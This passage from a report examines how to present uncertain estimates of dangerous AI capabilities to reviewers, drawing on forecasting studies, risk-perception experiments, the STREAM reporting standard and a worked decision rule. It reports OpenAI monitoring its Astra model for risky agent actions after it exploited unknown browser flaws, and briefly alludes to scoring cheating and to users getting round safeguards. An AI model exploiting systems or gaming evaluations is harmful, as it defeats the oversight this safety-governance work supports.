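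The work was so demanding that these experts covered only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the others, the researchers used LLMs in the role of experts. Where both gave estimates, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the LLMs did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The calculations also left out safeguards on the models and any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and offer them mainly to help experts identify where they disagree. Ziosi and colleagues similarly note that risk scores in general can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are.

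Hong and colleagues' trial was a rare chance to check experts' predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast its results. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
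| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although there were only 17 of them. People who know a subject well can still misjudge how novices will perform in it.

The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, 200 times as much. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The surprising result about capability had only a small effect on estimates of harm, perhaps because most of the forecasters saw novices with LLMs as a small part of the danger.

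The forecasts also moved closer together. But the respondents had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group. Ellsberg treated disagreement as one source of ambiguity, so agreement reached this way could make the probability look better known than it is.

Conditional forecasts link a test result to a risk more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises an earlier study in which 46 experts estimated the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in experiments. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

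Taken literally, the forecast implies that the risk was already about 1.5% a year. But a different group, which Parry and colleagues surveyed after o3's result, gave a median of 0.3% for a similar question. These figures don't contradict each other, because the people and the exact questions differed, but they show how much a risk estimate can depend on whom researchers ask and whether they mention a particular capability.

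Revising a calculation can also change the estimate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases with expert estimates to calculate the risk if AI enabled more science graduates to make dangerous viruses and helped them plan attacks. It puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% without this help and 1.0% with it. The paper's summary page gives 0.1% and 0.6% for nearly the same scenario, and describes all the forecasts as highly uncertain. The risk rises six- or sevenfold in both versions, so the relative increase may be more stable than the probabilities.

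Safeguards add further uncertainty. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that capability, they put the risk at 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The lower figure depends on how well those measures would work, so a reviewer who relies on it faces ambiguity about the safeguards in addition to ambiguity about the danger.

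### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

Experts can only estimate the probability of events that somebody has thought to ask about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on past losses covers only the first kind.

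One proposed method for estimating the risk of catastrophe uses two separate teams. The first writes detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe might unfold, including what could have prevented it or limited the damage. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision makers combine the estimates, and the process starts again with new scenarios. A United States terrorism insurance programme already does something similar, asking insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary bombing at a named street corner in Atlanta.

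Suppose the underwriters consider two scenarios. One has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost €100 billion, and the other has a 0.01% chance and would cost €1 trillion. Each adds €100 million to the expected yearly loss, for a total of €200 million. A third scenario that nobody has written down adds nothing to this estimate, however likely it is. If the underwriters include it, the total also depends on their guesses about its likelihood and cost.

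Carpenter and colleagues argue that this process can restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because the writers must turn a vague fear into a specific chain of events before the underwriters assign it a probability. Keeping the two groups apart should also make it harder for a team to defend its own story by giving it a high probability. But the case for the method rests on a mathematical model, not on a record of successful predictions about AI. Underwriters usually learn from past claims, and for an AI catastrophe they would have none. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate deep ambiguity, since even a long list of scenarios may leave out the one that happens.

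## How the form of an uncertain estimate changes judgement

Suppose two experts have estimated the chance that a new AI model will help cause a disaster. The reviewer who must decide what to do about the model could receive their estimate in any of four forms.

| Form | What the reader still has to guess |
|---|---|
| "10%" | How sure anyone is of the figure |
| "2% to 18%" | Which values inside the range are more likely |
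| "One expert says 2%, another 18%" | Which expert to believe |
| "Unlikely" | The number itself |

In the earlier example of a possible loss of 100, a reader who gives the two ends equal weight values halving the danger at 5 under any of the first three forms. A maxmin reader values it at 9 if the estimate is a range or a disagreement. So a reader may have a reason to treat a range differently from a single number, but neither rule gives a reason to treat a disagreement differently from a range.

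A reader given the word "unlikely" has to turn it into a number before calculating anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the word for any probability below 33%, so under its definition the expected loss could be anything up to 33.

### What readers see inside a range

A range gives only its two ends, so readers have to imagine how likely the values between them are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which ordinary readers did this in very different ways, whether the range described a probability or an outcome. The table shows how much these differences could matter for "2% to 18%". In its last two rows, the likelihood rises or falls in a straight line across the range.

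| How the reader imagines the range | Average chance of disaster | Chance that the true figure is above 14% |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 10% | 25% |
| Middle most likely | 10% | 12.5% |
| High end most likely | 12.7% | 44% |
| Low end most likely | 7.3% | 6% |

A reviewer who wants extra safeguards whenever there is at least a one-in-five chance that the danger exceeds 14% would ask for them under only two of these four readings.

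According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people who were good with numbers made more accurate estimates overall, but were also more prone to treat all the values in an interval as about equally likely. That assumption is often wrong. For example, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 11% to 60%. A true success rate of 30% would make that result about four to six times as likely as a rate at either end of the interval would.

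Readers may also interpret an uncertain estimate in the way that suits them. In both studies in *Seeing What You Want to See*, people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought more likely, even after the researchers allowed for differences in numeracy and reasoning ability. The effect was weaker when the correct interpretation was clear. Similarly, a reviewer who hopes to release a model might read "2% to 18%" as "probably near 2%", and a worried colleague as "probably near 18%".

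The same danger can be described as a "2% to 18% chance of disaster" or an "82% to 98% chance of safety", and the choice of wording may also affect judgement. Kuhn (1997) studied such framing effects for vague probabilities in *Communicating Uncertainty*, and noted that people generally treat a vague probability as worse than a comparable precise one, but sometimes prefer it. For example, students studied by Cornand and colleagues were more averse to ambiguity when a problem described the bad outcome.

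### The worse figure and the last figure

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (*Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, 1991) measured how people combine two figures for the same danger. They recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine moving to one of two areas where pollution could cause disease. For Area A, participants read the results of two studies, such as 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. For Area B, they saw a single known figure, which a computer adjusted until they judged the two areas equally bad.

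Each pair of figures had a midpoint of 175, so anyone who weighted the two studies equally would have answered 175 for Area B. The table shows the average answers.

| Figures for Area A, in the order shown | Dates of studies not mentioned | Second study more recent |
|---|---|---|
| 150, then 200 | 178 | 182 |
| 200, then 150 | 178 | 174 |
| 110, then 240 | 191 | 197 |
| 240, then 110 | 170 | 159 |

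Viscusi and colleagues conclude that people dislike ambiguity about a danger, and dislike it more when the figures are further apart. When people saw 110 and then 240 without dates, their average answer was 191, which is 9% above the midpoint of 175. Most of that difference comes from the order of the figures. When people saw 240 first, their average answer was below the midpoint. Averaging the two orders gives about 181 without dates and 178 with them, only 2% to 3% above the midpoint.

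Participants also differed in ways these averages don't show. The typical person answered at or near the midpoint, but a substantial minority ignored one of the studies. Of the 58 people who saw 110 and then 240 without dates, 13 answered 240, as a maxmin reader would. When people knew that the second study was newer, about a quarter relied on it completely, whether it gave the higher or the lower of the two widely separated figures. They had no information about the newer study's quality, though a newer study may well be better.

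Another task added a best estimate. People read that studies of a fatal cancer averaged 130 cases per million, and saw the lowest and highest results. Their average answer was 130.4 when the results ranged from 105 to 135, and significantly higher when they ranged from 125 to 155, although the typical person still relied on the stated average. A best estimate therefore seems to keep most readers' answers close to the average, though a high upper end still alarms some of them.

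The choices were hypothetical and the dangers were small. *Bayesian Decisions with Ambiguous Belief Aversion* (Viscusi and Magat, 1992) reports that aversion increases with the gap between the figures, but at a decreasing rate. Its sample was also 646 adults, so it is probably a second analysis of the same people and not a replication. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) found a similar aversion in a study of real worries, where households overvalued avoiding uncertain threats from drinking water, such as traces of medicines or weed killer.

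### Experts who disagree

Viscusi and colleagues' participants saw conflicting studies, but nobody was defending either result. Open disagreement between experts might affect readers more. Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) compared two equally believable sources that contradicted each other with two that agreed on an ambiguous message containing the same information. People generally preferred the sources that agreed and considered the conflicting ones less credible.

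Smithson suggests two reasons. Conflict makes readers suspect that somebody is incompetent or dishonest, and it forces them to disagree with at least one of the sources. There may be a third reason that doesn't involve suspicion. A range of "2% to 18%" allows for a true value near 10%, but if one expert says 2% and the other says 18%, neither believes the value is near 10%. The moderately ambiguity-averse chooser from the earlier example would value halving the danger at 7.1 if the chance were either 2% or 18%, but only at about 5.8 if every value in between were equally likely.

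For bad outcomes, though, Smithson's participants split almost evenly between preferring conflict and preferring ambiguity. They tended to prefer conflict when a bad outcome was very likely, perhaps because they could hope that the expert who thought it improbable was right.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, surveyed 80 people at American insurance companies, 52 of them actuaries. Each priced insurance against three imaginary hazards (fire, flood and hurricane) that would cause $100,000 of damage to a home. In each case, two modelling firms had estimated the yearly probability of damage. For one hazard the firms agreed on a precise figure, for another they agreed on a range, and for the third each confidently gave a different figure. The table shows average premiums for one year, excluding administrative costs. The averages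 are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| What the two firms reported | Average premium | Median premium |
|---|---|---|
| Both said 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both said 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One said 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 |

On average, insurers charged 25% more for the agreed range and 30% more for the disagreement than for the precise figure. Cabantous and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity aversion, but part of the increase comes from the numbers they chose. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is 25% higher than the precise figure of 1%, so an insurer who was neutral towards ambiguity and gave both figures equal weight would also charge 25% more.

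The researchers tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, and insurers still charged significantly more under ambiguity. However, they subtracted $1,125 in the ambiguous cases, when the expected loss was $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). Correcting the figure shrinks the difference by more than a third, although a rough calculation suggests it would remain statistically significant.

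The average premium was 4.5% higher when the firms disagreed than when they gave a range, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.45). Insurers charged somewhat more for floods and hurricanes when the firms disagreed, but not reliably. For fires they charged 8% less (*p* = 0.049). The medians differed more. Half the insurers charged at least $1,925 when the firms disagreed, close to the $2,000 that the more worrying estimate implies.

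Disagreement damaged the firms' reputation most where insurers expected experts to agree. In the fire scenario, all 26 insurers who saw a single agreed figure considered both firms competent, compared with 79% of those who saw an agreed range and 60% of those who saw conflicting figures. Perceived competence did not reliably drop for floods or hurricanes. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so a dispute about them looks like somebody's mistake, while a dispute about hurricanes may just reflect different climate models. New AI capabilities have little historical data, so they are more like hurricanes in this respect.

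Some of the mixed results may be explained by how people compare conflicting estimates with a range. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treated the two alike when they weighed either one against a smaller, certain payment. When they chose directly between conflicting estimates and an equivalent range, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting estimates. A reviewer who receives one report on one model doesn't make that direct choice, so the strong aversion may not arise.

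### Words and numbers

Writers often choose words such as "unlikely" because a number would look too precise, but readers then supply their own numbers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples of the public, in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey.

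In every sample, people read the probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This mistake would make a small chance of catastrophe seem larger than the writer meant, and a large chance seem smaller.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the sentences as they appear in the reports, together with the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw the numerical range beside the phrase every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Averaged over the four phrases, the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's definitions was about 27% with the table and about 40% with the numbers in the sentence. For "very unlikely", the shares were 16% and 32%. The numbers also helped readers distinguish the phrases and made estimates more similar across languages.

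So a glossary does not replace a number in the sentence, but even with the number there, most answers were outside the intended range. Some readers may have given their own opinion of the climate instead of saying what the sentence meant. The IPCC's definitions may also have contributed. Budescu and other colleagues derived new definitions from how Americans use the four phrases, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40% of those answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. People evidently use "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does.

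Neither group saw numbers alone, so the survey can't show whether adding words to numbers helps, and some later research has found no advantage in combining them. Language adds another difficulty. *Lost in translation?* found that British readers' interpretations of the IPCC's probability phrases differed somewhat from the official definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person.

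The journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma reported two IPCC authors' reactions to the 2014 survey. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, on the grounds that policymakers from 195 countries at a recent launch had understood the phrases and raised no serious objection. But someone who reads "unlikely" as 40% has no reason to object, because they don't know that the writer meant less than 33%.

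### Officials and negotiators

Intelligence agencies have often avoided stating probabilities as numbers. A 2015 memorandum from the US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. One argument for such rules is that a figure like "10%" creates an illusion of rigour. If it does, we would expect officials who read numbers to support risky actions more readily, give too much weight to the analysts' opinion or see less need for further information.

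Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested these predictions in preregistered survey experiments with 407 national-security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Contrary to the critics' fears, people who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than people who read them in words, and more willing to gather information first.

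For an AI model, the effect of numbers could depend on which option looks risky. If reviewers see release as the gamble, numbers might make them more careful. But if they see an expensive safeguard that may not work as the gamble, numbers might discourage them from using it.

Friedman and colleagues found that stating probabilities as numbers made the people producing the estimates more overconfident, especially the least accurate participants. Training may help, since two minutes of it significantly improved performance in a later study of 1,894 national-security officials (Friedman, 2025, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*).

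Even a clear estimate may not change an expert reader's mind. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, tested 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators, at the 2015 Paris climate conference, where Berger and Bosetti also ran their urn experiment. Participants first gave their own probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100. They then saw climate models' forecasts for an emissions path based on countries' pledges, and gave probabilities for that path.

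About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but on average their new answers stayed closer to their old ones than to the forecasts. The 140 business students who did the same task began with similar beliefs and moved further. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Some may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's negotiating position. Some may have doubted that emissions would follow the path described, in which case they would have been answering a different question rather than being stubborn.

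Participants saw the forecasts on one of three charts. The first showed the average and a box containing 90% of the models' forecasts. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the third chart were more likely to give answers close to the forecasts in all four temperature ranges except warming above 4°C. The students responded about equally to all three charts, so a test on students alone would have missed the effect.

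Policymakers found the chart with a dot for every model as credible as the others, even though it shows disagreement openly. That may be because the dots also show where most models cluster, whereas a statement like "One expert says 2%, another 18%" shows only the difference.

### Trust in the source

In a series of experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), including one on the BBC News website, people read news reports with numerical ranges. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, the ranges helped readers grasp how uncertain a figure was without undermining their trust in it or its source. Officials and journalists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. However, accepting a range around a published statistic is different from acting on a range of probabilities for a disaster.

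Viscusi and colleagues point out that a government may lose credibility if it announces a single number and later has to change it. If a developer reports "10%" and the next round of tests points to 16%, the first report looks wrong. A report of "2% to 18%" would have included the new result.

### How firm the evidence is

The best-established effect is that the public reads the IPCC's probability phrases as too close to 50%. This appeared in all 25 samples, as it had in earlier American surveys, and putting numbers beside the words reduced it. There is also good evidence that insurers charge more when the odds are vague. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found this among underwriters in 1995, and Cabantous found it among French actuaries in 2007. But all of these insurers set hypothetical prices, and in the American survey of insurers, ordinary averaging accounts for much of the increase.

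Disagreement between experts can make them seem less competent, but it does not consistently affect decisions about losses more than a range they agree on does. People may give more weight to the worse of two figures, but this effect was small on average, and the order of the figures could reverse it.

Lay readers supplied the findings on how people imagine the values within a range, how their worldviews affect their interpretation of it, and whether it reduces trust. The experiments with security officials and climate negotiators include professionals, but each needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of its effect. None of the experiments described here used estimates of AI capabilities or tested people who make decisions about AI models, so applying their results to reviewers is an inference from other fields.

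## Presenting a capability estimate to reviewers

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a *model report*, also called a system card, with results from its dangerous-capability tests. These reports vary widely in how much they reveal about the tests and the doubts about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

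STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues revised after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. The researchers consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it meets every criterion. The criteria cover how developers report a test, not how good the test is, so a full score doesn't show that a model is safe.

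### What STREAM requires

Many of the criteria deal with sources of uncertainty.

| Source of doubt | What a report must give for full credit |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Scores that would indicate the capability is present or absent, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Few attempts | A confidence interval or similar measure, and the number of runs |
| Test conditions | Prompts, tools, computing limits and active safeguards, with results under other conditions or a reason for not trying any |
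| Model version | How the tested version compares with the released one |
| Scoring | Who or what graded open-ended answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Comparison with people | Human scores with a margin of error, or another reference point and a reason for using it |
| Later improvement | How better tools and techniques might raise performance in the next three to six months |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long the team had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements |

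If a detail could help an attacker, the developer may give it privately to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body instead.

The paper illustrates each criterion with an invented example. In one, a developer announces in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test will be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because science undergraduates average 60% and the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of expert skill and would lead to further testing. A reviewer who saw a score of 70% without this explanation might take it as proof of danger.

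Test conditions can change a score substantially. In another example, an invented model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. With extra supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%, well outside that interval. In real tests, testers often remove a model's safeguards to see the worst case, but in two of OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, the version with safeguards scored higher.

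McCaslin and colleagues also recommend reporting the best score, because one dangerous answer may matter more than the average. A reviewer should read this score alongside the number of runs, since the best of 100 runs will usually score higher than the best of five.

The researchers had five people grade two real model reports to check that graders would apply the criteria consistently, and then clarified the wording. They did not test whether reviewers make better decisions when a report meets the standard.

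### Missing margins of error

McCaslin and colleagues say that many companies leave out key quantitative details of their tests. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, counted similar omissions in academic studies of bias in AI hiring tools. Of 28 reports of results, 21 gave only point estimates, and just four gave a measure of variability for every result. The proportion may be quite different for tests of dangerous capabilities.

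Their reanalysis of one hiring study shows why a margin of error may not be enough. A language model had ranked CVs that differed only in whether the name suggested a white or a Black man. Wilson and colleagues counted a ranking as discriminatory if it selected one group at less than 80% of the rate of the other, and 55% of rankings were (interval 54% to 57%). With the cut-off lowered to two-thirds, the figure fell to 21% (interval 20% to 22%). Neither interval reflects doubt about the right cut-off, just as METR's did not reflect doubt about how to score cheating. The researchers therefore suggested a wider range for the chance of harm, from about 20% to 57%.

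Wilson and colleagues also designed a one-page "AI Risk Report Card", which separates the severity of harm, the chance variation in the results and the assessors' lack of knowledge, then combines them into a single rating at the bottom. In their example, moderate harm and high uncertainty produce a rating of "very high risk", which a hurried reader might mistake for evidence of severe harm. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card is useful.

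### Rules for acting on doubt

Some developers' safety policies specify what a reviewer should do when the evidence is inconclusive, which a reporting standard does not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of concern for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

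On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

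On 18 August, when the evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it did. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and the model found and used two unknown flaws while taking it.

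OpenAI released Astra two days later, planning to limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI (2026) last amended the system card on 29 September, and the finding was unchanged.

OpenAI had acted under uncertainty before. In June 2025, it outlined stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

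A "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax the safeguards. Like the maxmin rule, it guards against a bad scenario regardless of how likely that scenario is, which makes it quick to apply. But a reviewer may be unable to rule out a capability whether the chance that it is present is 2% or 60%, and these probabilities may call for different safeguards. In Astra's case, later evidence supported the early caution, but one case can't show how often such caution is unnecessary.

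The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead requires a *safety margin*, an allowance for error when a developer compares a risk with the level it accepts. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that users get around. They report that developers often omit this margin.

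The Code also allows many ways of expressing an estimate, from a label such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Ziosi and colleagues find little specific guidance on how to present these estimates so that readers can use them without overlooking the uncertainty, and they list this gap as an open problem.

### Six successes in forty attempts

Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated attack in more than 20% of attempts. A new model succeeds in 6 of 40. The point estimate is 15%, so a reviewer who saw only that number would clear the model. But the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 29%, so the true success rate may well be above the threshold.

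To work out how likely that is, the reviewer needs a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each success rate seemed before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, after *s* successes in *n* attempts,

chance that the true rate is above *t* = chance of at most *s* successes in *n* + 1 attempts at a rate of exactly *t*

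Here it is the chance of at most 6 successes in 41 attempts at a rate of 20%, which is about 26%.

Whether 26% is too high depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that wrongly clearing the model would be nine times as costly as wrongly restricting it, where restricting means applying the extra safeguards. If *P* is the chance that the rate is above 20%, restriction has the lower expected cost when

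9 × *P* > 1 × (1 − *P*), which simplifies to *P* > 10%

At 26%, the expected loss is about 2.3 from clearing the model and about 0.7 from restricting it, so the developer should restrict it. This holds as long as wrongly clearing the model is at least about 2.8 times as bad as wrongly restricting it.

The uniform prior is convenient, but few people who know about AI models would consider a success rate of 95% as likely as one of 5%. A common alternative, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, lowers the 26% only to about 22%. Evidence from earlier models can change the estimate more. In the table, the reviewer starts with a uniform prior and counts each attempt by a similar earlier model as if the new model had made it. The last column assumes that skilled users' better prompts and tools would raise the success rate by a quarter, for example from 16% in the test to 20%.

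| Other evidence the reviewer counts | Chance of exceeding 20%, as tested | Chance if better tools raise the rate by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 51% |
| Earlier model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | 42% | 71% |
| Earlier model succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts | 9% | 27% |
| Earlier model succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts | 3% | 12% |

If the test had drawn out the new model's full ability, ten failures by an earlier model would be just enough to clear it. But counting those failures at full weight probably makes the estimate too low, because newer models are usually more capable. Even a modest allowance for better tools puts every row above the 10% cut-off.

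Testers could learn more by improving the tools than by repeating the same test. If the model succeeded in 30 of 200 attempts, also 15%, the chance that its underlying success rate exceeds 20% with the tools tested would fall to about 4%. With the allowance for better tools, the chance would still be about 38%.

The developer can turn this reasoning into a simple rule before testing starts. With a uniform prior and no allowance for better tools, the 10% cut-off means restricting the model after five or more successes in 40 attempts. With the allowance, the number falls to four. Four successes in 40 is a success rate of 10%, which leaves a safety margin of ten percentage points below the 20% threshold. With many more attempts, the success rate that triggers restriction would rise towards 16% rather than 20%, because of the allowance for better tools.

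### A one-page report

The next table shows the fictional case as it might appear on a single page for reviewers. The last column, which would not appear on that page, gives the evidence for including each part. "Tested" means researchers have studied something similar with other readers and subjects. "Inferred" means the support for including the part comes from reasoning or from practice elsewhere.

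| Part | Entry for the fictional model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | As tested, the model probably succeeds in less than 20% of attempts (74% chance). If better tools raised the rate by a quarter, it would be about as likely as not to exceed 20% (51% chance). | Tested: numbers beside words, with the public |
| Estimate and range | 6 of 40 attempts, or 15%. The 95% interval is 7% to 29%, and rates near 15% fit the result better than rates at either end. | Tested: a best estimate with a range, with shoppers. Inferred: describing which values are more likely |
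| Lower-bound warning | Users with better prompts, better tools or more computing power may succeed more often. | Inferred |
| Disagreements | One tester expects no gain from better tools, which implies a 26% chance of exceeding 20%. Another expects the success rate to double, which implies 89%. | Tested in part: showing separate forecasts, with climate policymakers |
| Untested assumptions | The attempts are independent. Real networks resemble the simulated one. Active defenders would not change the result. | Inferred |
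| What would change the verdict | At most 32 successes in 200 new attempts with the best available tools would clear the model. | Inferred |
| Decision rule, fixed before the test | Restrict if the chance of exceeding 20% is above 10%, allowing for a gain of a quarter from better tools. For 40 attempts, this means four or more successes. | Inferred |

The verdict is to restrict the model, since six successes is more than three.

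The two testers agree about the result and disagree only about what better tools would add. A single range from 26% to 89%, or an average, would hide this. If their views are stated separately, reviewers can see that giving the model better tools and testing it again could settle the dispute. The figure of 32 successes in 200 comes from applying the 10% cut-off to the new attempts alone, with no further allowance for better tools because the model would already have the best available.

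The page doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, which would need separate estimates of attackers, defences and damage. Reviewers could easily confuse that probability with a success rate in a simulation if the two appeared side by side.

Setting the rule before the test makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result. STREAM gives credit for this if the developer publishes the rule or shares it with a credible outsider beforehand. In the paper's example, the developer tells the British and American governments' AI institutes that it will move a model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more tests. This practice, called preregistration, is common in other sciences, but the claim that it helps with decisions about AI models is an inference.

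### A procedure for the panel

If a panel makes the decision, it could use the page as follows.

1. Before the test, the executives or officials responsible for the decision set the relative costs of the two mistakes, the cut-off and the voting rule.
2. Each member reads the page alone and writes down the chance that the model exceeds the threshold, with the main reason.
3. The chair shows everyone the answers without names, and the members discuss them, starting with the reasons for the highest and lowest.
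4. Each member answers again in private.
5. The chair applies the voting rule to the second answers, and keeps a record of both rounds and any dissent.

Writing answers down before the discussion keeps an early speaker from steering the others, and the record shows how much the discussion changed their answers. This step is an inference. Urn experiments have tested the effect of discussion, but the second private vote and the procedure as a whole are untested. Murray and colleagues used similar rounds of estimates with their cybersecurity experts but did not compare this method with others.

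Members estimate only a probability, because the relative severity of the possible outcomes is already fixed. If it weren't, a member who cared more about safety might give a higher probability in order to get the model restricted, and the others couldn't tell whether the disagreement was about the model or about what mattered.

The argument for stating the voting rule in advance is based on arithmetic, not on experiments with review panels. Suppose five panel members estimate the chance of exceeding the threshold at 3%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 60%.

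| Rule | Result with a 10% cut-off |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Clear, because only two members are above 10% |
| Middle answer | Clear, at 8% |
| Average answer | Restrict, at 17.6% |
| Any one member can restrict | Restrict |

With an odd number of members and a shared cut-off, the median estimate always gives the same verdict as a majority vote. The average makes sense if each member is equally likely to be right, but it lets one person decide the outcome by giving an extreme estimate. The median prevents this, but it also ignores a lone expert who has noticed something the others missed. Neither is clearly better, which is a good reason to choose between them before anyone knows whom the choice will favour.

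The panel also needs a default in case it runs out of time or cannot agree. If wrongly clearing a model would be much worse than wrongly keeping its safeguards, the safeguards should stay on until the panel votes to remove them.

Reporting only a vote can leave out useful information. In a fictional example from STREAM, three of the eight people on a safety team object to a "medium risk" rating. One is worried by what she saw in a user trial, another thinks the attempts to break the safeguards were too brief, and the third expects the model to improve faster than forecast. An outside panel upholds the rating by two votes to one. The company keeps the rating but brings forward the next tests and adds monitoring, which responds to some of the objections.

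### Delay, alarm and false precision

Some officials may worry that people will use a range as an excuse to wait. When the interval includes the threshold, asking for more tests sounds responsible, but if people can use the model without extra safeguards in the meantime, postponing the decision means accepting the risk. Restricting the model by default removes that problem, because the safeguards then stay in place during the wait. Restriction also has a drawback if the model is useful, for instance to people who repair security flaws. The developer should include that drawback when it compares the mistakes of restricting too much and restricting too little, and should set a date for the new tests.

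A range might also alarm people who notice only its upper end, just as some shoppers in Viscusi and colleagues' experiment relied entirely on the worse of two figures. Stating a best estimate and explaining what the percentage measures should help, although nobody has tested this with people who review AI models. Omitting the range would be worse here, because a reviewer who saw only "15%" would clear a model that the developer's own rule restricts.

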